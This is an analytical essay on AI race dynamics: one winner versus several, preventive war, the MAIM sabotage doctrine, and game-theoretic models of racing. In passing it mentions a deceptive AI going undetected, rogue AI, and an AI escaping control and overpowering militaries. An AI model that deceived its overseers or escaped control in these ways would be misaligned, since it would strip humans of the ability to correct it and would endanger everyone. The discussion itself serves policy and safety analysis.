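Many people would still prefer a world with no winner. *Two AI futures to choose from* accepts that such a world would have accidents and malicious use of AI. But a world with no winner would avoid the concentration of power that led to some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. Rival powers could check one another, and no single group could impose its values on everyone else. If one country adopted a disastrous policy, others could see the results and do something different.

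People would also get more than one chance to make AI safe. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that researchers in 2015 would not have known where to begin if they had to align GPT-4 without ever seeing it or its predecessors. They managed fairly well because they could learn from weaker systems. If the first AGI is too weak to take over the world, they can learn from its faults too. This is a strong argument for gradual progress, but not necessarily for many developers, since one careful developer could also build a series of slightly better systems and study each one.

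Having several AI developers can help if one system goes rogue. Societies survive with some criminals in them because most people cooperate and can restrain the rest. Similarly, a rogue AI might do only limited harm if most other systems were reliable and defending against an attack was no harder than making one. The harm from a software attack may be limited, since a company can often repair the flaw and restore its data. But if an engineered disease spread widely before anyone noticed, even many reliable AI systems might not be able to limit the harm.

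Rendall and colleagues warn that aligned AI might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems. An AI that uses some of its resources to help people will expand more slowly than one that uses them all to expand. Laws could counter this, just as countries ban child labour even though some firms would profit from it. But the systems supporting such laws would have to get them in place while still strong enough to enforce them.

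### One winner or several?

| Danger | If one side wins outright | If nobody wins |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping safety work to stay ahead | The main reason for it ends | Returns at each level of capability |
| A catastrophe caused by a small group | The winner could restrict access to AI | More likely as more groups gain access |
| A failure of the most capable AI | No comparable system can contain it | Others may contain it if defence is feasible |
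| Abuse of power | Other countries can't stop the winner | Rivals can resist abroad but do little at home |
| Gradual handover of decisions to AI | The winner can afford to hold back | Anyone who holds back may fall behind |

An outright victory would end the fear of being overtaken but create other dangers. Besides deliberate abuse by the winner, *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes several that could arise even if the founders meant well. People would compete intensely for control of the one organisation that mattered, and the most ruthless would often get to the top. An accident or attack there would affect everybody. A single organisation would also typically test its AI less thoroughly than a world of competitors would, so a deceptive system would be more likely to go undetected.

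People could also gradually lose influence after someone wins the race. Kulveit and colleagues write that governments would want AI because it is efficient and because, unlike officials, it does not form its own power base. Both reasons would still apply without a rival. A winner could keep people in charge, but it might not want to.

In the earlier illustration, five groups that each take a 1% risk every year are about as dangerous as one winner that takes a 5% risk. The winner would be safer than the five if it used its freedom from competition to slow down. It could be more dangerous if nobody could inspect it and it became careless.

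The case for a single winner is strongest if attacking is much easier than defending, because even one reckless group could then do irreparable harm. But it requires a winner that will be careful and give up some of its power, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that. If defence is feasible, a few powers that inspect one another and agree on limits look safer than a single ruler or an unlimited number of competitors, though they would still need to reach that agreement while competing.

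### Countries outside the contest

Most people live outside the United States and China. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that other countries have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. But a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI would affect everyone, whoever built the system, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes.

A country such as Kenya or Brazil faces much of the risk from an AI race but has no realistic chance of winning it. It has more reason to want careful development than to want either side to win, unless it expects one winner to treat it much worse than the other would. Taiwan, for example, plainly has reason to care who wins.

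Outsiders could benefit from several suppliers. If one raised its prices or demanded political favours, they could buy from another. But they would also be exposed to the mistakes of every developer, including those they never bought from. They would do best with many companies selling ordinary AI services and strict limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

Gradual disempowerment could also be harder on countries without major AI companies. The American or Chinese government could tax its AI companies and support people who lost their jobs. A country whose workers were replaced by foreign AI might have little to tax, and would have to ask another government for help.

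Joining the race is a poor answer for most of these countries. Chatham House criticises indexes that rank countries by readiness for AI. Some rely on data that may under-represent the Global South, and one gave having an AI strategy the same weight as the national rate of internet use. Chatham House suggests that openness, a free press, the rule of law and economic equality may be better signs that a country can use AI for the common good.

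The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are outside the race but supply machines or components that the leading developers need, so they could make safety testing a condition of sale. Most other countries would have to act together, for instance by refusing to buy AI from developers that don't allow independent testing.

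## What might a side that expects to lose do?

A government that thinks it is losing an AI race can gamble on systems it has barely tested, steal the leader's models, sabotage the leader's projects or go to war. A company is mostly limited to the first two. Any of these could cause a disaster before anyone has won, even if the leader means no harm, because fear of the leader could be enough to make the loser act.

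### Gambling and stealing

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows when a follower would gamble. Suppose the leader takes full precautions and is 0.4 ahead. The follower can overtake only by cutting its safety level to just under 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.3, letting the leader win is worth 0.7 to the follower, so it holds back. If the follower expects the winner to dominate it, enmity might be 0.9, which makes losing worth only 0.1 and gambling the better choice. A leader who foresees this has to lower its own safety level to 0.44 to stay ahead, so the follower's fear makes the leader's AI more dangerous too.

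Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the government thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction, it will build. But if it expected China to keep control of its AI, and thought defeat only half as bad as extinction, building and not building would be equally bad.

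Theft is less reckless, and it has worked before. Spies passed key information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman think the threat of theft leaves a US superintelligence project with a dilemma, because rivals will keep up if spies can get in and may use force if they can't. Extreme security would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, which a single attack could destroy.

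A rival that expects to steal future models therefore has less reason to bomb data centres now. Better security could thus increase the risk of war while reducing other risks. This is a poor argument for lax security, since a thief may run the stolen model with fewer precautions. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

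### Why fight now?

A preventive attack can make sense to a declining power even if both sides would prefer peace. Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 30 to either country (50 − 20), so both would rather split the 100 equally.

Now suppose that next year B will have AI that raises its chance of winning to 95%. Fighting then would be worth −15 to A, so B could demand the whole prize. B would like to promise an equal split, because a war today is worth only 30 to it as well. But once B has the AI, nothing forces it to keep the promise. If A expects to end up with less than 30, it does better by fighting now.

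Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Against racing to AGI* argues that preventive war is most plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. American advocates of racing have made such a promise harder for China and Russia to believe. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has publicly called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

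Nuclear weapons make fighting much less attractive. If war does 60 worth of damage to A instead of 20, fighting now is worth −10, and A would rather give up the whole prize. It would still fight if it expected to lose much more than the prize, such as its independence.

A side that expects to lose might also hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman describe a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. The attacker would bet that its victim, also afraid of a nuclear war, would not escalate. It would have to strike before the superintelligence was ready.

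They name three conditions under which a country could develop superintelligence without a serious risk of war, but doubt that any would help much. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race them. It might hide the project, but one that size would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

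A rival that is far behind has less hope of winning, and so more reason to attack. This is a drawback of a wide lead, which some people want so that the leader has room to be careful. Katzke and Futerman cite the Intelligence Rising game, in which runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict, though players in a game risk nothing by going to war.

### How likely is an attack?

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have studied this question in the most detail. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

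Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a later version of their work. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, the risk depends on four things:

- what kind of shift in power a state expects
- how well the various ways of attacking would work
- what they would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind has time to catch up.

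A possible explanation for the finding about monopolies is that a state with a monopoly, though winning, is about to lose it and has better weapons than the rival it fears. A country trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack an opponent that may already be stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja's parallel with American action against Iran's nuclear programme fits this pattern, because a nuclear power was acting against a country without the bomb. But the United States let its own nuclear monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union.

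### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If states are likely to sabotage one another's AI projects anyway, the threat of sabotage might discourage them from starting the most dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this idea in 2025 as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals have a motive whether or not they expect the bid to succeed, because a state that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, and one that keeps control could dominate everyone.

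Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, because sabotage is relatively easy. Hackers could quietly spoil a training run, and missiles could destroy a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

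The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, the rival instead acts before the project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM therefore needs neither a reliable threat of retaliation nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage.

MAIM requires that rivals can see one another's projects, reach them, and understand what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend being open about data centres, building them far from cities, and clearly communicating escalation ladders, which set out how responses would become more severe. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting a project so heavily that rivals see the protection as a step towards war. Their main red line, the activity that would justify sabotage, is AI research that runs entirely without people.

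Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM can work only if governments already believe in it. A government that did not think superintelligence was dangerous, or did not think its rivals feared it, would have no reason to expect sabotage.

#### Is there a clear red line?

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, which require a state to communicate a red line clearly and commit credibly to punishing anyone who crosses it. He concludes that MAIM, as proposed, doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney similarly compare MAIM with MAD, where the red line is an unmistakable one, a nuclear attack.

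Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while outsiders might struggle to tell whether a company's AI does all of its research or 90% of it.

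Abecassis also worries that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this would take months to years in most projections, and that inspections could make earlier red lines possible. This reasonably answers the concern about speed, but rivals would still have to agree to the inspections.

#### Would the threat deter anyone?

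Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose success is worth 100, and the end of the programme is worth 0 however it happens. Even with a 90% chance of sabotage, going ahead has an expected value of 10, minus the money spent. The threat deters only if sabotage comes with a further penalty. If sabotage also brought trade sanctions worth −20 to the state, for example, the expected value would fall to −8.

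Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to divert money and effort into protecting its projects, which would slow it down, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That is true, but they are describing a long campaign of sabotage more than deterrence.

A campaign like that might not stay limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states at war have carried out rather few cyberattacks with very large effects. If AI also helped developers find and fix flaws in their own software, hacking might stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. MAIM would probably be temporary, since better algorithms and chips may eventually let developers advance without giant data centres.

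#### False alarms

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr returns to the RAND critique, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

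Even a good intelligence agency could be wrong most of the times it warns that a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this in a given year, and the agency would detect it 90% of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival isn't close. A warning would then have only about a 16% chance of being right. A government that expected to lose its independence might still act on it.

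Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is largely right, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage will be under more pressure to act on a doubtful warning than one that hasn't. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would have the foresight to act at all, as does Abecassis. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when the stakes are low.

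#### Should data centres be easy to attack?

MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Burdette and Demelash recommend nearly the opposite. If AGI requires enormous computing power, they argue, countries should spread it over many well-protected data centres, so that an attack would be harder and achieve less. Mazarr agrees, arguing that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM would turn first strikes into a policy. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to protect themselves in case the promises fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or restricting it.

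Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja mainly about how suddenly superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps that affect some fields long before others, so that nobody gains complete dominance at any single moment. In that case, a country that is behind can wait, and protecting data centres is the safer policy. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that automated research could take one country far ahead of the rest. Heavy protection could then convince a rival that it had to attack before the work was complete. Protection is therefore likely to be least provocative if countries build it early, while nobody thinks superintelligence is close.

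### Reasons for doubt, and why they may not last

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr likewise says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual.

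Chinese leaders are less likely to attack while they doubt that AI will become very powerful, but they could change their minds. IAPS also expects China to follow American AI closely, with capable spies. Its leaders might start to believe in powerful AI because they had just learned that an American project was succeeding, when they would have the least time to respond. Rendall and colleagues think a state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders need to know how powerful AI could become, but believing it could make them more willing to attack.

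AI capability is hard to observe, so a government may never be sure enough to attack. But the same uncertainty can let both sides believe they would win a war. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had disabled some of its defences.

#### Nuclear weapons in an AI race

A race could also make nuclear war more likely even if no one deliberately attacks a rival's AI. A country that fears being disarmed by a rival's AI has reason to be ready to launch its missiles sooner, even if the fear is unfounded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, leaving the victim unsure how to respond.

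A government that is losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also mention Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. AI could make better decisions than frightened people, but faster decisions leave less time to telephone the other side. Governments in a race also have less time to find out whether the AI can be trusted.

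#### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there becomes a war.

A blockade of Taiwan could hurt American AI without an attack on American soil, so a Chinese government that feared losing the race might think it less dangerous than bombing a data centre in Virginia. Export controls make a blockade more tempting, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if the factories stop. But American data centres would still have the chips they had already installed, so a blockade would do little to stop a project that was months from success. It would be more useful in a race that China expected to last for years.

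Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more AI chips at home. China would then gain less from a blockade of Taiwan, though the United States might also have a weaker reason to defend the island. If China moved ships towards Taiwan during a political dispute unrelated to AI, an American government preoccupied with the race might think China was trying to cut off its chips, and respond more forcefully than it otherwise would.

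### Race risk or outcome risk?

The risk of preventive war comes mainly from the race itself, but the likelihood of war also depends on what the losing side expects the winner to do. A country would have little reason to fight if it expected to lose only some export markets, but it might risk a great deal to keep its independence.

Slowing down might not be enough to prevent a war. A leading side that developed AI slowly and carefully could still frighten its rivals if they expected it to dominate them eventually. The leading side could reduce the danger without slowing down if it found a convincing way to limit what it could do to its rivals after it won.

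## When is it worth racing to stop a rival from winning?

A government that fears a rival's victory can race to prevent it, but racing makes a catastrophe more likely no matter who wins. To compare the two dangers, the government has to measure both on the same scale.

### How bad would losing have to be?

Count a catastrophic loss of control as a harm of 1. Let q be the chance that this happens, p the country's own chance of winning, and h the harm it would suffer if the rival won and kept control of its AI. This h works like enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so an h of 1 means that a rival's victory would be as bad as the catastrophe. The country's expected harm is

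q + (1 − q)(1 − p)h.

The formula multiplies h by 1 − q because a rival benefits from winning only if there is no catastrophe.

Let h be the harm from a rival's victory, measured as a fraction of the harm from losing control of AI. Suppose that if a country holds back, there is a 10% chance that someone loses control of AI and, if no one does, the country has an even chance of winning. Its expected harm is 0.10 + 0.45h. Racing doubles the chance of losing control to 20% but raises the country's chance of winning to 80%, so its expected harm becomes 0.20 + 0.16h. Racing is better only if h is more than about 0.34, that is, if the country thinks a rival's victory would be more than about a third as bad as losing control.

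All these figures are invented, and the answer changes a good deal if they do.

| Change to the example | Harm if it holds back | Harm if it races | Racing is better if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 + 0.45h | 0.20 + 0.16h | 0.34 |
| Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 25% | 0.10 + 0.45h | 0.25 + 0.15h | 0.50 |
| Racing raises it to 30% | 0.10 + 0.45h | 0.30 + 0.14h | 0.65 |
| A country that holds back still has a 70% chance of winning | 0.10 + 0.27h | 0.20 + 0.16h | 0.91 |

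The 25% row could describe a race that also adds about a 5% chance of a catastrophic war. The last row could describe a country that has a long lead or whose rival slows down when the country does. Such a country gains little by racing, so it should race only if defeat would be almost as bad as the catastrophe.

Even someone who dreads a rival's victory may estimate a fairly low h, because h averages over everything the rival might do after winning. Suppose a winner has a 50% chance of getting far enough ahead to dominate other countries and a 60% chance of then imposing lasting rule on them. If such rule would be 0.8 times as bad as the catastrophe, h is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is too low to justify racing in any row of the table.

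The formula also treats the country's own victory as harmless. If that victory carried an expected harm of 0.1, because a few people might seize power afterward, the threshold in the original example would rise from 0.34 to 0.41. A country can also lower h without racing. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which would make a rival's lead less dangerous.

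The value of h may also differ between a government and humanity as a whole. A state that sees conquest as the end of its existence might put h near 1, whereas for humanity a conquered country is much better than extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. On that view, hardly any added chance of catastrophe is worth taking. A government concerned only with national survival could reason correctly from its own values and still take a risk that most people on earth would reject.

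### If the rival would be less careful

The example assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever wins. If it isn't, let a be the chance that the country loses control of its own AI after winning, and b the chance that the rival does. The expected harm is then

pa + (1 − p)(b + (1 − b)h).

Suppose a is 5% if the country takes its time, while b is 30%. With an even chance of winning, the country's expected harm from holding back is 0.175 + 0.35h. If racing raises its chance of winning to 80% and its own risk to only 10%, its expected harm is 0.14 + 0.14h. Racing is then better even if h is 0, because it makes the more reckless rival less likely to win. But if haste raises the country's own risk to 20%, racing is better only if h exceeds about 0.21. If haste raises that risk to 30%, the same as the rival's, h must exceed about 0.60.

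So a careful developer can have a good reason to race, as long as racing doesn't make it nearly as careless as its rival. But its rival may also believe that it is the more careful one. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan calls the extra motive this belief creates a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of avoiding one, as the racer sees them. If the loss would be 100 and a developer thinks it has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe while its rival has only 80%, the premium is 10. If the loss would be 1,000, the premium is 100. The people who worry most about catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals.

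Tan thinks Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified building AI quickly in roughly this way, but they can't all be the most careful. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that some companies are more careful than others, but a developer is a poor judge of whether it is one of them, since it wants to go ahead and knows more about its own precautions than about its rivals'.

### If the rival responds

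A rival may race because the other side does, or hold back if it expects the other side to hold back. The calculation so far leaves this out, because it takes the rival's behaviour as given. Game theorists represent how the two sides' choices depend on each other with a table of payoffs for each combination of choices.

Advocates of racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Both sides would prefer neither racing to both racing, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so they both race. *Against racing to AGI* starts from this game and changes the payoffs in three steps. Higher numbers are better.

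| Version | Neither races | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| 2. Counting the risks of a race | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| 3. Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| 4. Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

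In version 2 a race has become more dangerous, but each side still does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. In version 3, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is strictly speaking true, because racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back. But racing is still better against a rival that races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

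They warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful, but the order is enough to cause the problem. The risks of racing and the doubts about dominance don't by themselves show that a country should hold back, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer several further arguments for that conclusion.

#### Changing what the rival does

They argue that no rival is certain to race no matter what, and that a country's racing makes its rival more likely to race too. The rival may decide it must race to protect itself, or wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible.

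This can reverse the result in version 3. Suppose the rival would hold back 60% of the time if the country did, but only 20% of the time if the country raced. Holding back is then worth 1.8 on average (0.6 × 3) and racing is worth 1.4 (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1). If the rival instead held back 40% of the time whatever the country did, holding back would be worth 1.2 and racing 1.8. So the case for restraint depends on how strongly the rival responds, and on whether it can tell what the country is doing in time to respond.

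Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. They suggest in a footnote that catastrophes such as human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, the payoff when both race might be −1 instead of 1, and a country would do better to hold back and get 0. But a rival racing alone can also cause a catastrophe, so that 0 would have to fall too. The footnote therefore supports restraint only to the extent that two racers are more dangerous than one.

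#### Cooperation

Version 4 raises the payoff from 3 to 5 when neither side races. Countries could agree on compulsory safety tests, share research on alignment and on preventing misuse, or jointly decide not to build AGI until they understand it better. If breaking the agreement left a country worse off than keeping it, careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit there are few concrete ideas for enforcing such an agreement beyond severe economic sanctions.

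The game is now a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too.

The 5 is somewhat generous, though, because two countries might both decline to race without sharing research or inspecting each other, and they would then get few of the extra benefits. Version 4 shows that successful cooperation would be better than racing alone, but not that a country can get that cooperation just by deciding not to race.

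### Do the reasons for racing argue against it?

Katzke and Futerman also conclude, by a different argument, that states face a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing need to assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both premises but argue that, if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous because it carries a serious risk of preventive war and of a coup at home.

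The premises also affect the risk of losing control. If a system able to defeat every other military escaped control, it could also defeat the military of the country that built it. The very fast progress needed to get that far ahead would also leave people less time to keep their systems under control, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn.

Anyone who raises h by assuming that the winner will dominate everyone has to raise q as well. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes both a terrifying rival and an easily controlled American superintelligence. But it doesn't settle the question, because the case for racing depends on how much each quantity rises. If h goes from 0.2 to 0.9 while racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25%, the case for racing gets stronger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't rule this out.

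Their payoffs make mutual restraint very valuable. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table matches this description only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player whose choices run along the top.) With these numbers, a side does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine.

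#### How much trust is enough?

Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect. In Katzke and Futerman's earlier example, the United States builds superintelligence because a 20% chance of a Chinese project worries it more than a 10% chance of losing control of its own. An inspection agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even though the United States still couldn't be sure China was complying.

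Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because countries often fail to agree on inspections, given what else the inspectors might learn. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it exposes a country's defences. This balance is easiest to strike when the military technology is clearly different from civilian technology and isn't widely used in the rest of the economy or the armed forces.

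Katzke and Futerman conclude that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but controls on superintelligence could work. A superintelligence project would need huge, visible data centres, and no economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make such a project harder to identify.

This may already be too optimistic. The companies closest to superintelligence sell general-purpose models to the public and use the same models to speed up their own research. An inspector who found a very large data centre would still have to work out whether it was serving customers, training next year's product or automating AI research. Governments may be able to tell these uses apart by measuring how much computing power goes to each, but that requires much closer access than counting buildings in satellite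 images.

### Where the game changes

Other models calculate when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, first considers a country whose rival isn't building superintelligence. If the country also holds back, it gains and loses nothing. If it builds, it either gains W or causes a catastrophe and loses D. Building has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D).

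If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%, and at 99 times as bad, to 1%. Above the threshold, neither side has any reason to break an agreement not to build if it expects the other to keep it. The harm of losing to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that isn't building can't win.

A commenter on the post objects that winning might be worth much more than this suggests. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a fast race as their chance to live almost indefinitely. The post's author replies that government officials probably don't think this way, though the heads of AI companies might. If so, a chief executive could be in a prisoner's dilemma at a level of risk that would make a government prefer mutual restraint.

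In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, and the other gets a separate payoff from adopting the technology later. They find that the race isn't always a prisoner's dilemma. Countries accelerate if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived downside of acceleration. If the downside is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

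A simplified version shows why. Suppose A is 10 and B is 4, a country that accelerates alone always comes first, and countries moving at equal speed have an even chance. If one or both accelerate, each country's payoff falls by c. If neither accelerates, each expects 7. When c is 2, a country that accelerates alone gets 8, so each is tempted to do it. When c is 4, it gets only 6, so each would rather keep to the slower pace if the other does. But if the other accelerates, a country does better by accelerating too, for either value of c, because it then has an even chance of coming first.

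Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they set up ways to coordinate, based on shared knowledge of the dangers. In their model, both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, which simplifies the mathematics but doesn't match the relationship between Washington and Beijing. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, reaches a bleaker result. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that cooperation would bring the most growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

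### A catastrophe that deters nobody

In most of these games, a country that is certain its rival will race should race too. Tan gives an extreme example in which two sides are ready to deploy a powerful AI. Deploying lowers a side's payoff by 1, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would lower each side's payoff by 100. The winner takes a prize worth V and the loser gets nothing.

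A side that deploys first expects 0.9V − 10 − 1. A side that lets its rival deploy expects −10, because a catastrophe would hurt it just as much. The −10 appears in both, so it doesn't affect the choice, and each side prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than about 1.1. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 12.2. Between these two values, both sides rush to deploy even though each expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

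If the harm from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the top of the range rises to about 112 and the bottom stays at 1.1. So a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either side, and it widens the range in which they deploy against their own interests. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence is different because a country can usually avoid a nuclear war by not striking first, so the harm from the war does affect its choice.

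Sharing the prize would help, because nobody would gain by going first if the loser were sure to get half. In this example, a guaranteed share of about 48% would make both sides wait until the prize justified the risk to the two of them together. Tan also considers making a developer put up a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Removing the problem entirely would require a deposit twice as large as one side's loss from a global catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

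#### What the result assumes

The size of the catastrophe stops mattering only because Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. He says explicitly that he is describing a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start one. If the rival would use the extra time to make its AI safer, or wouldn't deploy at all, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

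Whether to race also depends on whether two racers are more dangerous than one, as they are in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose a country's rival is certain to race. If the country holds back, the rival can take more care, so the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and the country still has a 10% chance of winning. If it joins the race, the chance of catastrophe is 25% and its chance of winning is 50%. Joining is better if h exceeds about 0.26. If joining didn't raise the chance of catastrophe, as Tan assumes, it would be better at any h above 0.

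In a reply to a comment on the LessWrong post, its author makes a similar point. The post's model assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first decides whether it is safe for everyone. If the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, holding back could be the better choice even against a rival that races.

If a race is certain to happen, the case for racing is therefore stronger, but the danger still matters. Governments can also act before they reach the point Tan describes. Tan expects that the leader would stop rushing and judge the AI on its merits if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy. He warns that monitoring could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a country that saw its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

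### Would China race anyway?

The argument that the United States has to race depends on what China would do if the United States didn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and resources supports the view that it is racing to AGI. They add that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models had open weights. They would expect governments in a real race to spend more and guard their technology more closely.

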